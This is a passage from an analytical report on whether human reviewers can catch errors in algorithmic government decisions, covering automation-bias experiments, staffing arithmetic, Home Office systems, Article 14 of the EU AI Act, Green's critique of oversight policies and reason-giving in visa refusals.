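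The researchers trained two kinds of model on the applicants' results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

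Professionals followed both AIs to the same extent, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation, so they were rejecting advice that was good by the standard of the task.

Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. Reviewers may thus disagree with a system in nearly half of all cases and still reproduce its bias in their decisions overall.

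Gaudeul and colleagues also found that personal preferences influenced choices equally with a fair AI, a generic AI and no AI. Professionals did follow the generic AI more often when its advice matched their preferences, but the simplest reading is that advice and preference each influence choices separately, not that professionals adhered selectively. A recruiter who likes German applicants will agree more often with an AI that favours them, but she would have chosen many of them anyway.

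*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. On the second, people who follow an AI's preference only 55% of the time also considerably reduce its effect on decisions, along with the benefit of whatever accuracy the AI had.

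Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions turned out to be right, so they could not learn when to trust the AI or themselves.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Advice about benefit rules is closer to the work of a public authority. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that benefit agencies commonly make. One question was whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.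 She may only if she is elderly or disabled.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set in advance at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%:

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
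| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often did not know the answer. The gain from good suggestions was 27 percentage points. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which describes an evaluation of the same chatbot, puts the average improvement at 40%, a relative figure that fits a rise from 49% to about 70%. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in real offices, where caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

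The averages do not show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 mostly difficult questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without help, 73% with a right suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell by roughly two-thirds. Many caseworkers therefore got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

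This is automation bias in the sense of the first comparison, between machine advice and no advice. No group received advice from a human, so the experiment doesn't show that caseworkers would have resisted a wrong suggestion from a colleague. It is therefore compatible with the Dutch results.

The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, further improvements helped the caseworkers less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau". When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were right, nearly every departure from them was a mistake.

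The caseworkers both over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot because they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones, so they accepted too many of the wrong ones and too few of the right ones. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often.

On the 35 questions, caseworkers gave the right answer after 19% of wrong suggestions and a wrong answer after 27% of right ones. If those rates held generally, adding a caseworker would improve on the chatbot's own answers only if the chatbot were wrong at least about 60% of the time. This comparison is a little harsh, since someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can still pick another wrong option. Caseworkers did better on the test as a whole, keeping up with the chatbot until it was right about 80% of the time.

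Some features of the experiment probably made the caseworkers look worse than they are. Only 63% passed an attention check, although those who failed did not score significantly lower. The researchers asked participants not to use a search engine or any other outside tool. The caseworkers also advise applicants across a dozen programmes, while the officials who decide applications have more training in the rules of a single programme.

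### Two scores for the same applicant

All these participants knew they were in a study. The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment within the 2021–22 admissions round of a highly selective American university. Admissions officers there see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how the university treated similar applicants in the past.

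Giving real applicants false scores to study how officers respond would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues used scores from two models of nearly equal accuracy, neither known to be worse. They trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, usually one to three points apart. For each applicant, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

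Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant. It did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, and displaying the higher score had no positive effect among applicants whom at least one model had placed in the top two bands.

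Officers nonetheless admitted applicants with high scores far more often than those with low scores. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs. But the same pattern would appear if no officer ever looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict such officers' decisions. A record of how often decisions matched the scores would therefore have suggested heavy reliance on them, even though the experiment suggests that officers relied on them very little.

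Lee and colleagues use a measure they call algorithmic sensitivity. It is close to the counterfactual reading of decisional value but captures only the net effect. If a higher score helped some applicants but led an officer to reject others out of annoyance, the two effects would cancel out.

The estimate is also less precise than one might expect from such a large sample. Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly lie between a loss of 0.2 percentage points and a gain of 1.1. On a base of 4%, a gain of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out that officers simply follow the score, but not that it influences them modestly. Because every applicant had a score, the experiment doesn't show what officers would have done without one. It also doesn't show that their decisions were good, because there is no agreed right answer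 about whom a university should admit.

### Why the results differ

Whether a study finds automation bias depends partly on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some studies of experts doing familiar work did find the bias, but in a much weaker form. People paid by the task gain by clicking through quickly, and the survey suggests that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants' lack of incentive to decide carefully.

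A benefits officer with a daily target may have the same incentive, even though she is a professional. The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. In many offices, approving a hit takes one click while rejecting it requires a written justification, so the finding about extra work probably transfers better than most.

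The timing of machine advice can matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) reports two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Staff nearly always keep RisCanvi's ratings, although only 18% of its positive predictions prove correct. The real interface shows the machine's assessment first and offers two buttons, to validate or modify it, so users never have to state their own view. In the experiments, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

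Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a judge's prediction as depending on three things: the recorded facts that the algorithm also has, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner. Experimenters usually give people and the machine the same facts to make the comparison fair. This removes the relevant facts that only the human would have but leaves the noise, which makes it hard for a human to improve on a competent model.

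Reviewers who have information that a model lacks have a basis for replacing its output. Admissions officers could read recommendation letters that the models had never processed. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University that Lee and colleagues review, about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly rested on context that the algorithm did not have.

The university's admissions officers barely reacted to a score, while American immigration officers halved their releases when ICE's tool stopped recommending release. The difference is probably due to the status of the outputs. The admissions score came with no recommendation or threshold, and nobody had to justify a decision that went against it. An ICE officer who wanted to release someone had to go against an explicit recommendation and often persuade a supervisor. Most laboratory experiments don't reproduce this pressure,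 because participants can reject the advice without anyone objecting.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker than its prominence in the debate suggests. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, but did not vary the time allowed. Lee and colleagues did not vary it either, although they mention that rising application numbers had put the officers under strain.

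### From predictions to database hits

Most of these experiments concern predictions, so they have the same limits as the bail studies as evidence about verification. The caseworker experiment comes closest to testing how officials handle a hit, because its questions already had right answers. But the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and looking things up is what verification consists of. The result therefore applies to officials who have only the screen and their memory. HMRC's temporary staff were roughly in that position before they suspended a payment, but an officer who investigates a hit has little in common with them.

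Officials may also find a hit harder to doubt than a prediction. Sele and Chugunova told participants how far off the model's predictions tended to be, and a score of seven out of ten is clearly an estimate. "Departed 3 March, no return recorded" gives no sign of uncertainty, even if the link between the two records was marginal. To test whether this matters, an experiment would have to present the same wrong information as a fact to some officers and as a probability to others.

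Errors are also much more frequent in experiments than in some real caseloads. The worst chatbot was wrong on 21 of 45 questions, so a caseworker had plenty of chances to notice its mistakes. If one entry ban in a hundred is out of date, an officer in Lisbon may handle hits for weeks without seeing a false one.

Selective adherence could do more harm with hits than with teachers' evaluations. A match that suggests a claimant has secretly moved abroad fits a common suspicion about people with foreign names. If officers behave like the participants in the second Dutch experiment, they will spot a false match more often when they would not have suspected the claimant. If the screening rule already selects by nationality, the same stereotype could affect both the rule and the review.

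Machine advice may also make individual assessment worse. Lee and colleagues cite a later experiment by Green and Chen in which risk scores made predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations, in ways that could undermine a policy's aims. The equivalent for Reis would be an officer who correctly establishes her absence but gives too little thought to her dying father because the absence is at the top of the screen.

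Tools that summarise a file or draft the decision can also keep evidence from the officer. The caseworkers could read the client's details beside the chatbot's suggestion, and the admissions officers had the whole application, so both could notice when the advice conflicted with the evidence. If software leaves the dentist's receipt out of its summary, an officer who reads only the summary will not see the conflict, however sceptical she is. Her rate of agreement would then be no evidence of her attitude to machines.

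An authority could test its own officers by adapting the admissions design. Two matching rules can be equally accurate overall and still flag different people. The authority would send an officer the files of everyone flagged by either rule and randomly show her the result of one rule or the other. When only one rule had flagged a claimant, some officers would see a hit and others would not. If the authority then investigated all these cases before stopping any payment, it would learn how often a hit changes an officer's decision, and whether a false hit changes it as often as a correct one.

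## What a reviewer needs in order to correct a decision

An authority that ran this test might find that its officers approve nearly all false hits. Training would help only if they lacked a skill. To correct a false hit, an officer also needs evidence that the match did not use, some idea of how the hit arose, enough time, the power to reject the hit, and no reason to fear doing so. If even one of these is missing, she will often approve the hit.

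### Evidence and knowledge of the match

The officer learns nothing new by rereading Ana Reis's departure record, however long she spends on it. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) therefore recommend that benefits staff see the raw data a claimant supplied as well as the system's interpretation of it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, published their guidance with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. The guidance also notes that recipients are better placed than staff to spot a bad match, since they know when a record isn't theirs. Writing to Reis before the decision is therefore one of the easiest ways to get the officer independent evidence.

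A second automated check can look independent of the first when it isn't. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions into 21 policy topics under eight different set-ups. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders' choices. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, as some questions fit two topics. Even so, eight matching answers from one model are much weaker evidence than eight from separate sources.

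An officer who knows how the hit arose knows which mistake to look for. If the software linked two records by name and date of birth, she should first check that they belong to the same person. If it linked them by passport number, they probably do, and she should check whether the traveller came back. If she doesn't know how the hit arose, she has to either check everything, which she rarely has time for, or trust the hit.

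Explanations can also make decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation of why an output is plausible gives the reader a reason to accept it. A benefits officer would probably gain more from learning how the hit could be wrong, for example that the flight data do not cover ferries or that the two names differ by a letter.

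### What adequate time costs

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 hits a month. After leave and training, a full-time officer works 18 days a month and spends six hours a day on cases, or 108 hours in total.

officers needed = hits × minutes per hit ÷ 60 ÷ 108

At five minutes each, the hits take 833 hours to review and the agency needs eight officers. At 45 minutes each, they take 7,500 hours and it needs 70. An officer can compare the names and look at one other screen in five minutes. In 45 minutes, she can also read the file, search the payroll records and telephone the claimant. An agency that budgets for eight officers has in effect decided not to telephone most claimants, even if its manual calls for careful review.

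Whether the 62 extra officers are worth paying for depends on how many hits are false. Assume that the short review catches 20% of false hits and the long one catches 80%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 hits are false, the long review prevents 1,200 more wrongful decisions and takes about five and a half extra hours of an officer's time for each one. If only 100 are false, it prevents 60 more and takes 111 extra hours for each. The agency might then do better to spend the money on helping people who challenge a decision.

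A mixed system needs fewer officers. If every hit gets five minutes and the 2,000 most doubtful get another 40 minutes, the agency needs about 20 officers. This works only if a person or software can tell which hits are doubtful.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to count such costs before they adopt a system, because they will probably offset some of the hoped-for savings. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they cannot provide timely oversight. For a benefit match, this would mean continuing to pay until an officer had reviewed the hit. The agency would then pay for its own backlog, which would give it a reason to hire enough people.

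### Competence, authority and the price of disagreement

An officer who cannot interpret a payroll record will see nothing in it that contradicts the hit. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for its temporary staff, but responded by postponing it. Individual assessment requires a different competence, mainly knowledge of the law, which someone good at searching databases may not have.

The EDPS recommends showing officials examples of the system's past failures, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write more cautiously that it is not yet clear what training should look like or which competencies staff need, so agencies should monitor whether their training works.

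A reviewer who can reject a watchlist match may still be unable to correct the record behind it. In November 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a system that lets border officers search watchlists. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. When Helios replaced it in October 2024, the Home Office left corrections to the owners of the original data but set up no dedicated way to report errors to them. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the Home Office also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record to correct. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records.

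An officer who realised that a traveller was not the person on the watchlist might have let her through, but the next officer would have seen the same hit. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Border officers could evidently recognise many errors once they had somewhere to report them.

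Officials with formal authority to change a decision may also face consequences for using it. The EDPS reports that some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited changes to the computer's profiles because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The tiny share of profiles that counsellors changed may therefore reflect pressure from managers more than counsellors' trust in the software.

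Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income benefit recipients had reported, and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing these notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number issued. Teaching staff about automation bias would not have helped much, because careful reviewers would still have fallen behind on their targets.

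### A tool that asks for reasons only when officials disagree

A little extra paperwork can also discourage officials from disagreeing with a recommendation. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends which cases its immigration enforcement staff should consider for action next. It applies rules, rather than machine learning, to data such as nationality, travel, criminal record and markers of vulnerability. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation or, under some rules, puts it on hold.

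The campaign group Privacy International (2025) studied the Home Office's training guides for IPIC users. It reports that caseworkers who reject a recommendation must enter an explanation and make sure that IPIC does not take in the case again for the same recommendation. Those who accept one do not have to explain why. Computer Weekly reported that the group filed a complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025, arguing that such "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

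The Home Office had already defended the tool in a freedom of information dispute. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's claims that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, and that an accepted recommendation takes effect only if someone also enters it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of certain documents, and did not examine how well caseworkers review the recommendations.

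The Home Office's points do not contradict the report about explanations. If accepting a recommendation means more typing later in another system, the difference in effort may be smaller than it appears on IPIC's screen. Asking officials why they reject a recommendation is also useful, because their answers can reveal a bad rule, but the Home Office learns much less about why they accept one. In its first reply to the person who requested the documents, the Home Office said it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. These checks may find faults in the rules but would not show whether caseworkers notice them.

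The Home Office could settle the question by asking a random half of caseworkers to explain their acceptances too, and having experienced staff judge a sample of recommendations from both halves. If the group that explained every decision accepted fewer inappropriate recommendations and at least as many appropriate ones, the present design would be at fault.

### Designing a review that can find errors

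Several changes to the review itself might help, although few have much evidence from public administration. The best supported is to record the official's own judgement before she sees the output. In the experiments modelled on Catalonia's prison tool, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban rely on those experiments when they advise agencies to test the order in which staff see information.

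This is harder to arrange for data matching, because the officer opens a file only when there is a hit. The agency could mix in some files without hits, or withhold the details of the hit at first and ask a neutral question, such as where the claimant appears to have been living since March. The officer would answer from the payroll record and the correspondence before seeing the border data. Either method takes longer than showing her everything at once.

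If officers must give reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, rejecting a hit no longer takes more explanation than accepting one. There is good evidence that people correct fewer errors when corrections take more work, but it doesn't show that explaining an approval makes anyone think harder. Officers who have to explain thousands of approvals will soon paste in a standard sentence. That is harder to do with a narrower question, such as "What evidence other than the match shows that the claimant is abroad?", and an officer who leaves the answer blank has a reason to investigate.

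Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays. The screener learns at once whether she caught or missed the item, and the EDPS presents this as a way to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. A benefit agency could add invented claimants with false hits to the queue, as long as the system could not send them letters or change real payments. If officers caught 30 of 50 such hits, their detection rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the office has a serious problem, but not to rank officers who have each seen only a few test cases.

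The test cases must include information that reveals the error. A weapon is visible in an X-ray image, but a false hit can look the same as a true one on an officer's screen. If the agency inserts only obvious mistakes, such as a claimant with the wrong date of birth, officers may score well on the test and still approve every false hit on people who came home by ferry.

Re-examining a random sample of approvals measures performance on real cases. The EDPS warns that this finds errors only after the decision has taken effect and does nothing for people whose cases are not in the sample. An agency can reduce the first problem by delaying sampled decisions until the second review is complete. People outside the sample still don't benefit unless the agency uses what it finds to reopen similar cases.

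Assigning a second reviewer to every case would protect more people but roughly double the cost of review. If each reviewer misses 40% of false hits and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16%. But two officers who see the same incomplete screen will tend to miss the same false hits. The EDPS notes that reviewers can work in sequence or separately, and that separate review keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. Reviewers working in sequence may also each assume the other has done the checking.

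Most agencies will instead try to choose which cases reach a human. British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. Yorke tested a version of this on the parliamentary questions, in which any label with an extracted score below 0.99 would go to a reviewer. The eight set-ups were about equally accurate, but the share of labels they would have sent to a reviewer ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

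In the standard set-up, the rule selected 36.0% of the labels for review. Accuracy was 69.6% overall and 83.6% among the labels it did not select, so about two-thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the rule selected 0.9% of the labels and at most about 3% of the errors. Yorke cautions that in this set-up the score may come from a point before the final answer. An authority could easily overlook this technical fault if it knew only that a person reviewed the uncertain cases.

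Match scores have a similar limitation. They can identify doubtful links between two names, but Reis's passport number would match perfectly even if she had returned by road. If an agency sends officers only the low-scoring links, they will never see this kind of error, so it should also send them a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Yorke notes that a public authority that puts a system into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

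Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in suitable measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to take. These measures must enable the people overseeing the system to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names and associates particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

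These provisions cover knowledge, competence and authority quite well. They do not expressly require time or evidence from outside the system, although an authority that provided neither could hardly claim to support its staff. Yorke also finds that organisations still make important choices about how to carry out and evaluate review. A provider can document a sensible interface, and an authority can train its staff, without either measuring how many wrong outputs those staff catch.

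Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule doesn't cover a fingerprint check at a counter, because the person takes an active part.

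The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are the fields where authorities are most likely to use such systems. Officers at a busy border may have no time for a second opinion, but the same time pressure makes the first officer's mistakes more likely.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining visa applications. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a later deadline, the end of 2030, for AI components of the EU's large migration databases, such as SIS and ETIAS, if they entered service before August 2027.

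These duties will usually not apply to plain data matching. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. Software that compares passport numbers, or flags anyone without a recorded return after eight weeks, only executes such rules. Face recognition meets the definition, and so probably does a matching program that has learned from examples how much weight to give each field. Hand-written screening rules may fall outside it even when an authority uses them for a purpose on the high-risk list.

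The boundary between AI and other software makes sense for a law about AI, but it has little to do with what a reviewer needs. If an officer cannot see the source records, she may find a crude rule as hard to check as one learned from data. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on whether software counts as AI, so it can still apply to a simple data match.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

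In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that rules like these can work. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and policy documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. The others mostly emphasise that officials keep their discretion, or require human involvement to be meaningful.

Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them. Second, if the oversight does not work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security, lets governments adopt faulty or controversial tools, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff.

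He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than banning government use of algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. The agency should reject any tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, however many people would supervise it.

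The first flaw is less general than Green suggests. Much of the research concerns making predictions rather than checking facts, and the payroll check in HMRC's pilot spared several hundred people a suspension. But this supports Green's proposal more than it weakens it, since an agency with a good check should be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

A common reply is that imperfect review still beats none. Suppose 2,000 of an agency's 10,000 hits are false, and its officers catch 30% of the false hits and discard no correct ones. They save 600 people from a wrongful decision, and 1,400 still suffer one. If the agency would otherwise have acted on every hit, the officers have done a great deal of good.

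Without reviewers to point to, however, the agency might have had to use a stricter match that produced 5,000 hits, of which 250 were false. Even with no review, only 250 people would then have suffered a wrongful decision, but the agency would also have missed 3,250 correct hits. Whether poor review is better than none therefore depends on what the agency would have done without it, and Green's claim about the second flaw concerns this question.

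His proposal is difficult in practice because an agency can hardly prove that review works before anyone has reviewed anything. The agency could run the match on a sample of cases, have officers review the hits, and investigate every case independently before changing any payments. This would take months and delay the recovery of money from people who are not entitled to it. For a small programme with mild consequences, the study might cost more than the errors it prevented.

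The EDPS largely agrees with Green about the problem. It concludes that human oversight cannot fix a system's inherent flaws and should be combined with institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before use. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs. Without them, evidence from different agencies would be hard to compare. But most of its practical advice is about making the individual reviewer more effective, and Green would presumably want proof that this advice works before an agency relied on it.

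Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. They write that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces the likelihood of harm, but Green argues nearly the opposite in the article they cite for this. In their own summary of the research, they are much more guarded and acknowledge that people struggle to judge algorithmic advice even with training.

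Their guidance does improve on Green's proposal in one respect, because it treats approval as something an agency can lose. They want agencies to report regularly on a system's effects, so that officials and the people affected can decide whether its use is still justified. They also want senior staff to investigate if officials suddenly start overruling the system less often. HMRC, for example, piloted one process for its Child Benefit checks and rolled out another, so an approval based on the pilot would have protected claimants only if it had lapsed when HMRC moved the payroll check.

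## Reasons, responsibility and remedies

Even a review that an agency has tested and approved will let some wrong decisions through. The person affected then needs to learn why the authority made the decision, find someone who has to answer for it, and get it reversed. All of this is harder when one authority supplied the hit and another acted on it.

### What useful reasons contain

Suppose the benefit agency writes to tell Ana Reis that she "no longer satisfies the residence condition". That is a legal ground, but she can't answer it because she can't tell whether the agency has confused her with another woman, missed her return or rejected her explanation for being away.

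A useful letter would tell her that the border agency had supplied a record showing that an Ana Reis with her date of birth had boarded a flight on 3 March. It would explain that the software flagged her because it found no return within eight weeks. It would add that an officer had searched the payroll records and found no wages since February, but had not tried to contact her.

Each item supports a different reply. If Reis knows which record the agency used, she can show that she missed the flight. If she knows the rule, she can point out that she came home by road. If she knows who supplied the record, she knows where to have it corrected. And if she really is abroad nursing her father, she can use the account of what the officer did to show that nobody asked her why she had left.

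Software could fill in most of this letter, because the matching program already holds the record, its source and the rule. The officer would only need to spend time describing her own work. Her account also reveals the most about the review, because an officer who merely opened the hit and approved it must either write that down or make something up. An auditor could check her account against the log of the records she consulted.

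### R.N.N.S. and K.A.

In *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), better known as *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered two visa refusals that gave almost no reasons. R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, applied in June 2017 for a Dutch visa to visit the parents of the Dutch citizen he married that August. K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands. EU law lets member states ask to be consulted on visa applicants from particular countries, and the Dutch foreign minister refused both applications because another member state had objected.

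Each applicant received a standard form on which an official had ticked the sixth of 11 boxes, meaning that one or more member states considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or a state's international relations. The official had not named the objecting state or specified the threat. R.N.N.S. learned only during his court case that Hungary had objected. He asked Hungarian diplomats in several countries for an explanation but got none, and he couldn't find out which Hungarian authority had made the objection. K.A. guessed correctly that the objection to her came from Germany, but the minister declined to ask Germany for its reasons.

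The Court held that the right to an effective remedy requires the refusing authority to name the state that objected and the specific ground, and where appropriate to give the essence of the reasons. The refusing authority must also tell the applicant which authority in the other state can explain how to challenge the objection there.

Under the judgment, a Dutch court may check that the objection concerned the right person, that the authorities followed the consultation procedure and that they gave adequate reasons. It may not examine whether Hungary was right to object, which is a matter for the Hungarian courts. Frasca observes in a commentary on the case that the Court strengthened the duty to give reasons but complicated the remedy. K.A., who lives in Saudi Arabia, might have to bring one case in the Netherlands and another in Germany.

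One practical argument for dividing the work this way is that a Dutch judge who overruled the German officials would do so without having seen whatever evidence they have about K.A. The Court also tried to prevent applicants from being left without a remedy in either state. The refusing state must have procedures that give applicants a practical chance to exercise their rights before a court finally dismisses their appeal. For instance, the refusing state could request information from the objecting state or let that state take part in the case.

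Dutch courts can therefore correct a false hit on the wrong person, but not one on the right person that rests on another state's bad assessment. The second mistake is probably also harder for an applicant to prove, because a birth certificate can show that she is someone else but no document can show that she isn't a threat.

### The ETIAS refusal form

After this judgment, the Commission wrote the ETIAS refusal form, which is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022). The form is based on a provision of the ETIAS Regulation, *Article 38 Notification on the issue or refusal of a travel authorisation* (2020), which requires a refusal notice to state the grounds, how and by when to appeal, and how to exercise data protection rights.

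The form works well for the simplest hits. If Helen Marsh, the Canadian architect, is refused because SIS lists her passport as stolen or contains an entry ban against her, the official ticks a box that mentions SIS and enters the state concerned. If another state's negative opinion counted against her, the form names that state and, if she can appeal against the opinion, includes a link to the procedure. The official must also write something in a field for the relevant facts and additional reasoning before the software will produce the letter.

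An official who refuses someone over a hit from a screening rule ticks "security risk", "illegal immigration risk" or "high epidemic risk" on the form, none of which mentions a rule. Marsh would learn that an authority considers her likely to overstay, but not that a rule flagged her because of her age, occupation and city. Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that she might not even know that profiling had played a part, since the general information the regulation requires for the public doesn't mention it. The form also has no box for a passport that only Interpol lists as stolen, so an official who refused her for that reason would presumably tick "security risk".

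Accountability then depends on what is written in the free-text field. The software can check that the field is not empty, but it would accept "the applicant presents a risk of illegal immigration" as readily as a real explanation. Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, argues that reasons need both a factual and a legal basis, and that a general description of a profiling system cannot clarify an individual case.

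The forms for withdrawing an authorisation are slightly worse. The entry-ban box on the revocation form has no space for the name of the state, although the one on the refusal form does. If an official revokes Marsh's authorisation because of a new Austrian ban, she will not know which state to ask unless the official mentions Austria in the free text.

People who knew the screening rules could lie to get round them, which gives authorities a reason to keep the rules secret. This concern is fair for occupation and education, which applicants declare themselves, but weak for age, sex and nationality, which are in the passport. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose a compromise based on the Court's judgment about air passengers, *Ligue des droits humains*. The Court held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though the authority need not reveal the criteria to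 them during the administrative procedure. If the case reaches court, both the judge and the person concerned must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, except where this would threaten state security.

Under their proposal, an official who based a refusal on a database would identify the database and the state that entered the data. If the refusal began with a screening rule, the official would explain in plain language how the screening works and why it produced this hit, then set out the facts and law considered. Marsh might read that the rule concerned past overstaying by travellers with a similar profile, and that the official had refused her because her employer denied knowing her. She could respond to her employer's denial even without knowing the exact rule.

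Visa applicants will be told less about why they were refused. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, the current visa refusal form has 17 boxes, and an official could tick any of four without revealing a hit from a screening rule. The Commission and legislators did not adapt the form when they added profiling to the visa system, and its field for additional remarks does not appear to be mandatory. *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* requires officials to fill in that field when another state has objected, but a hit from a screening rule is not such an objection.

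### Rights to an explanation

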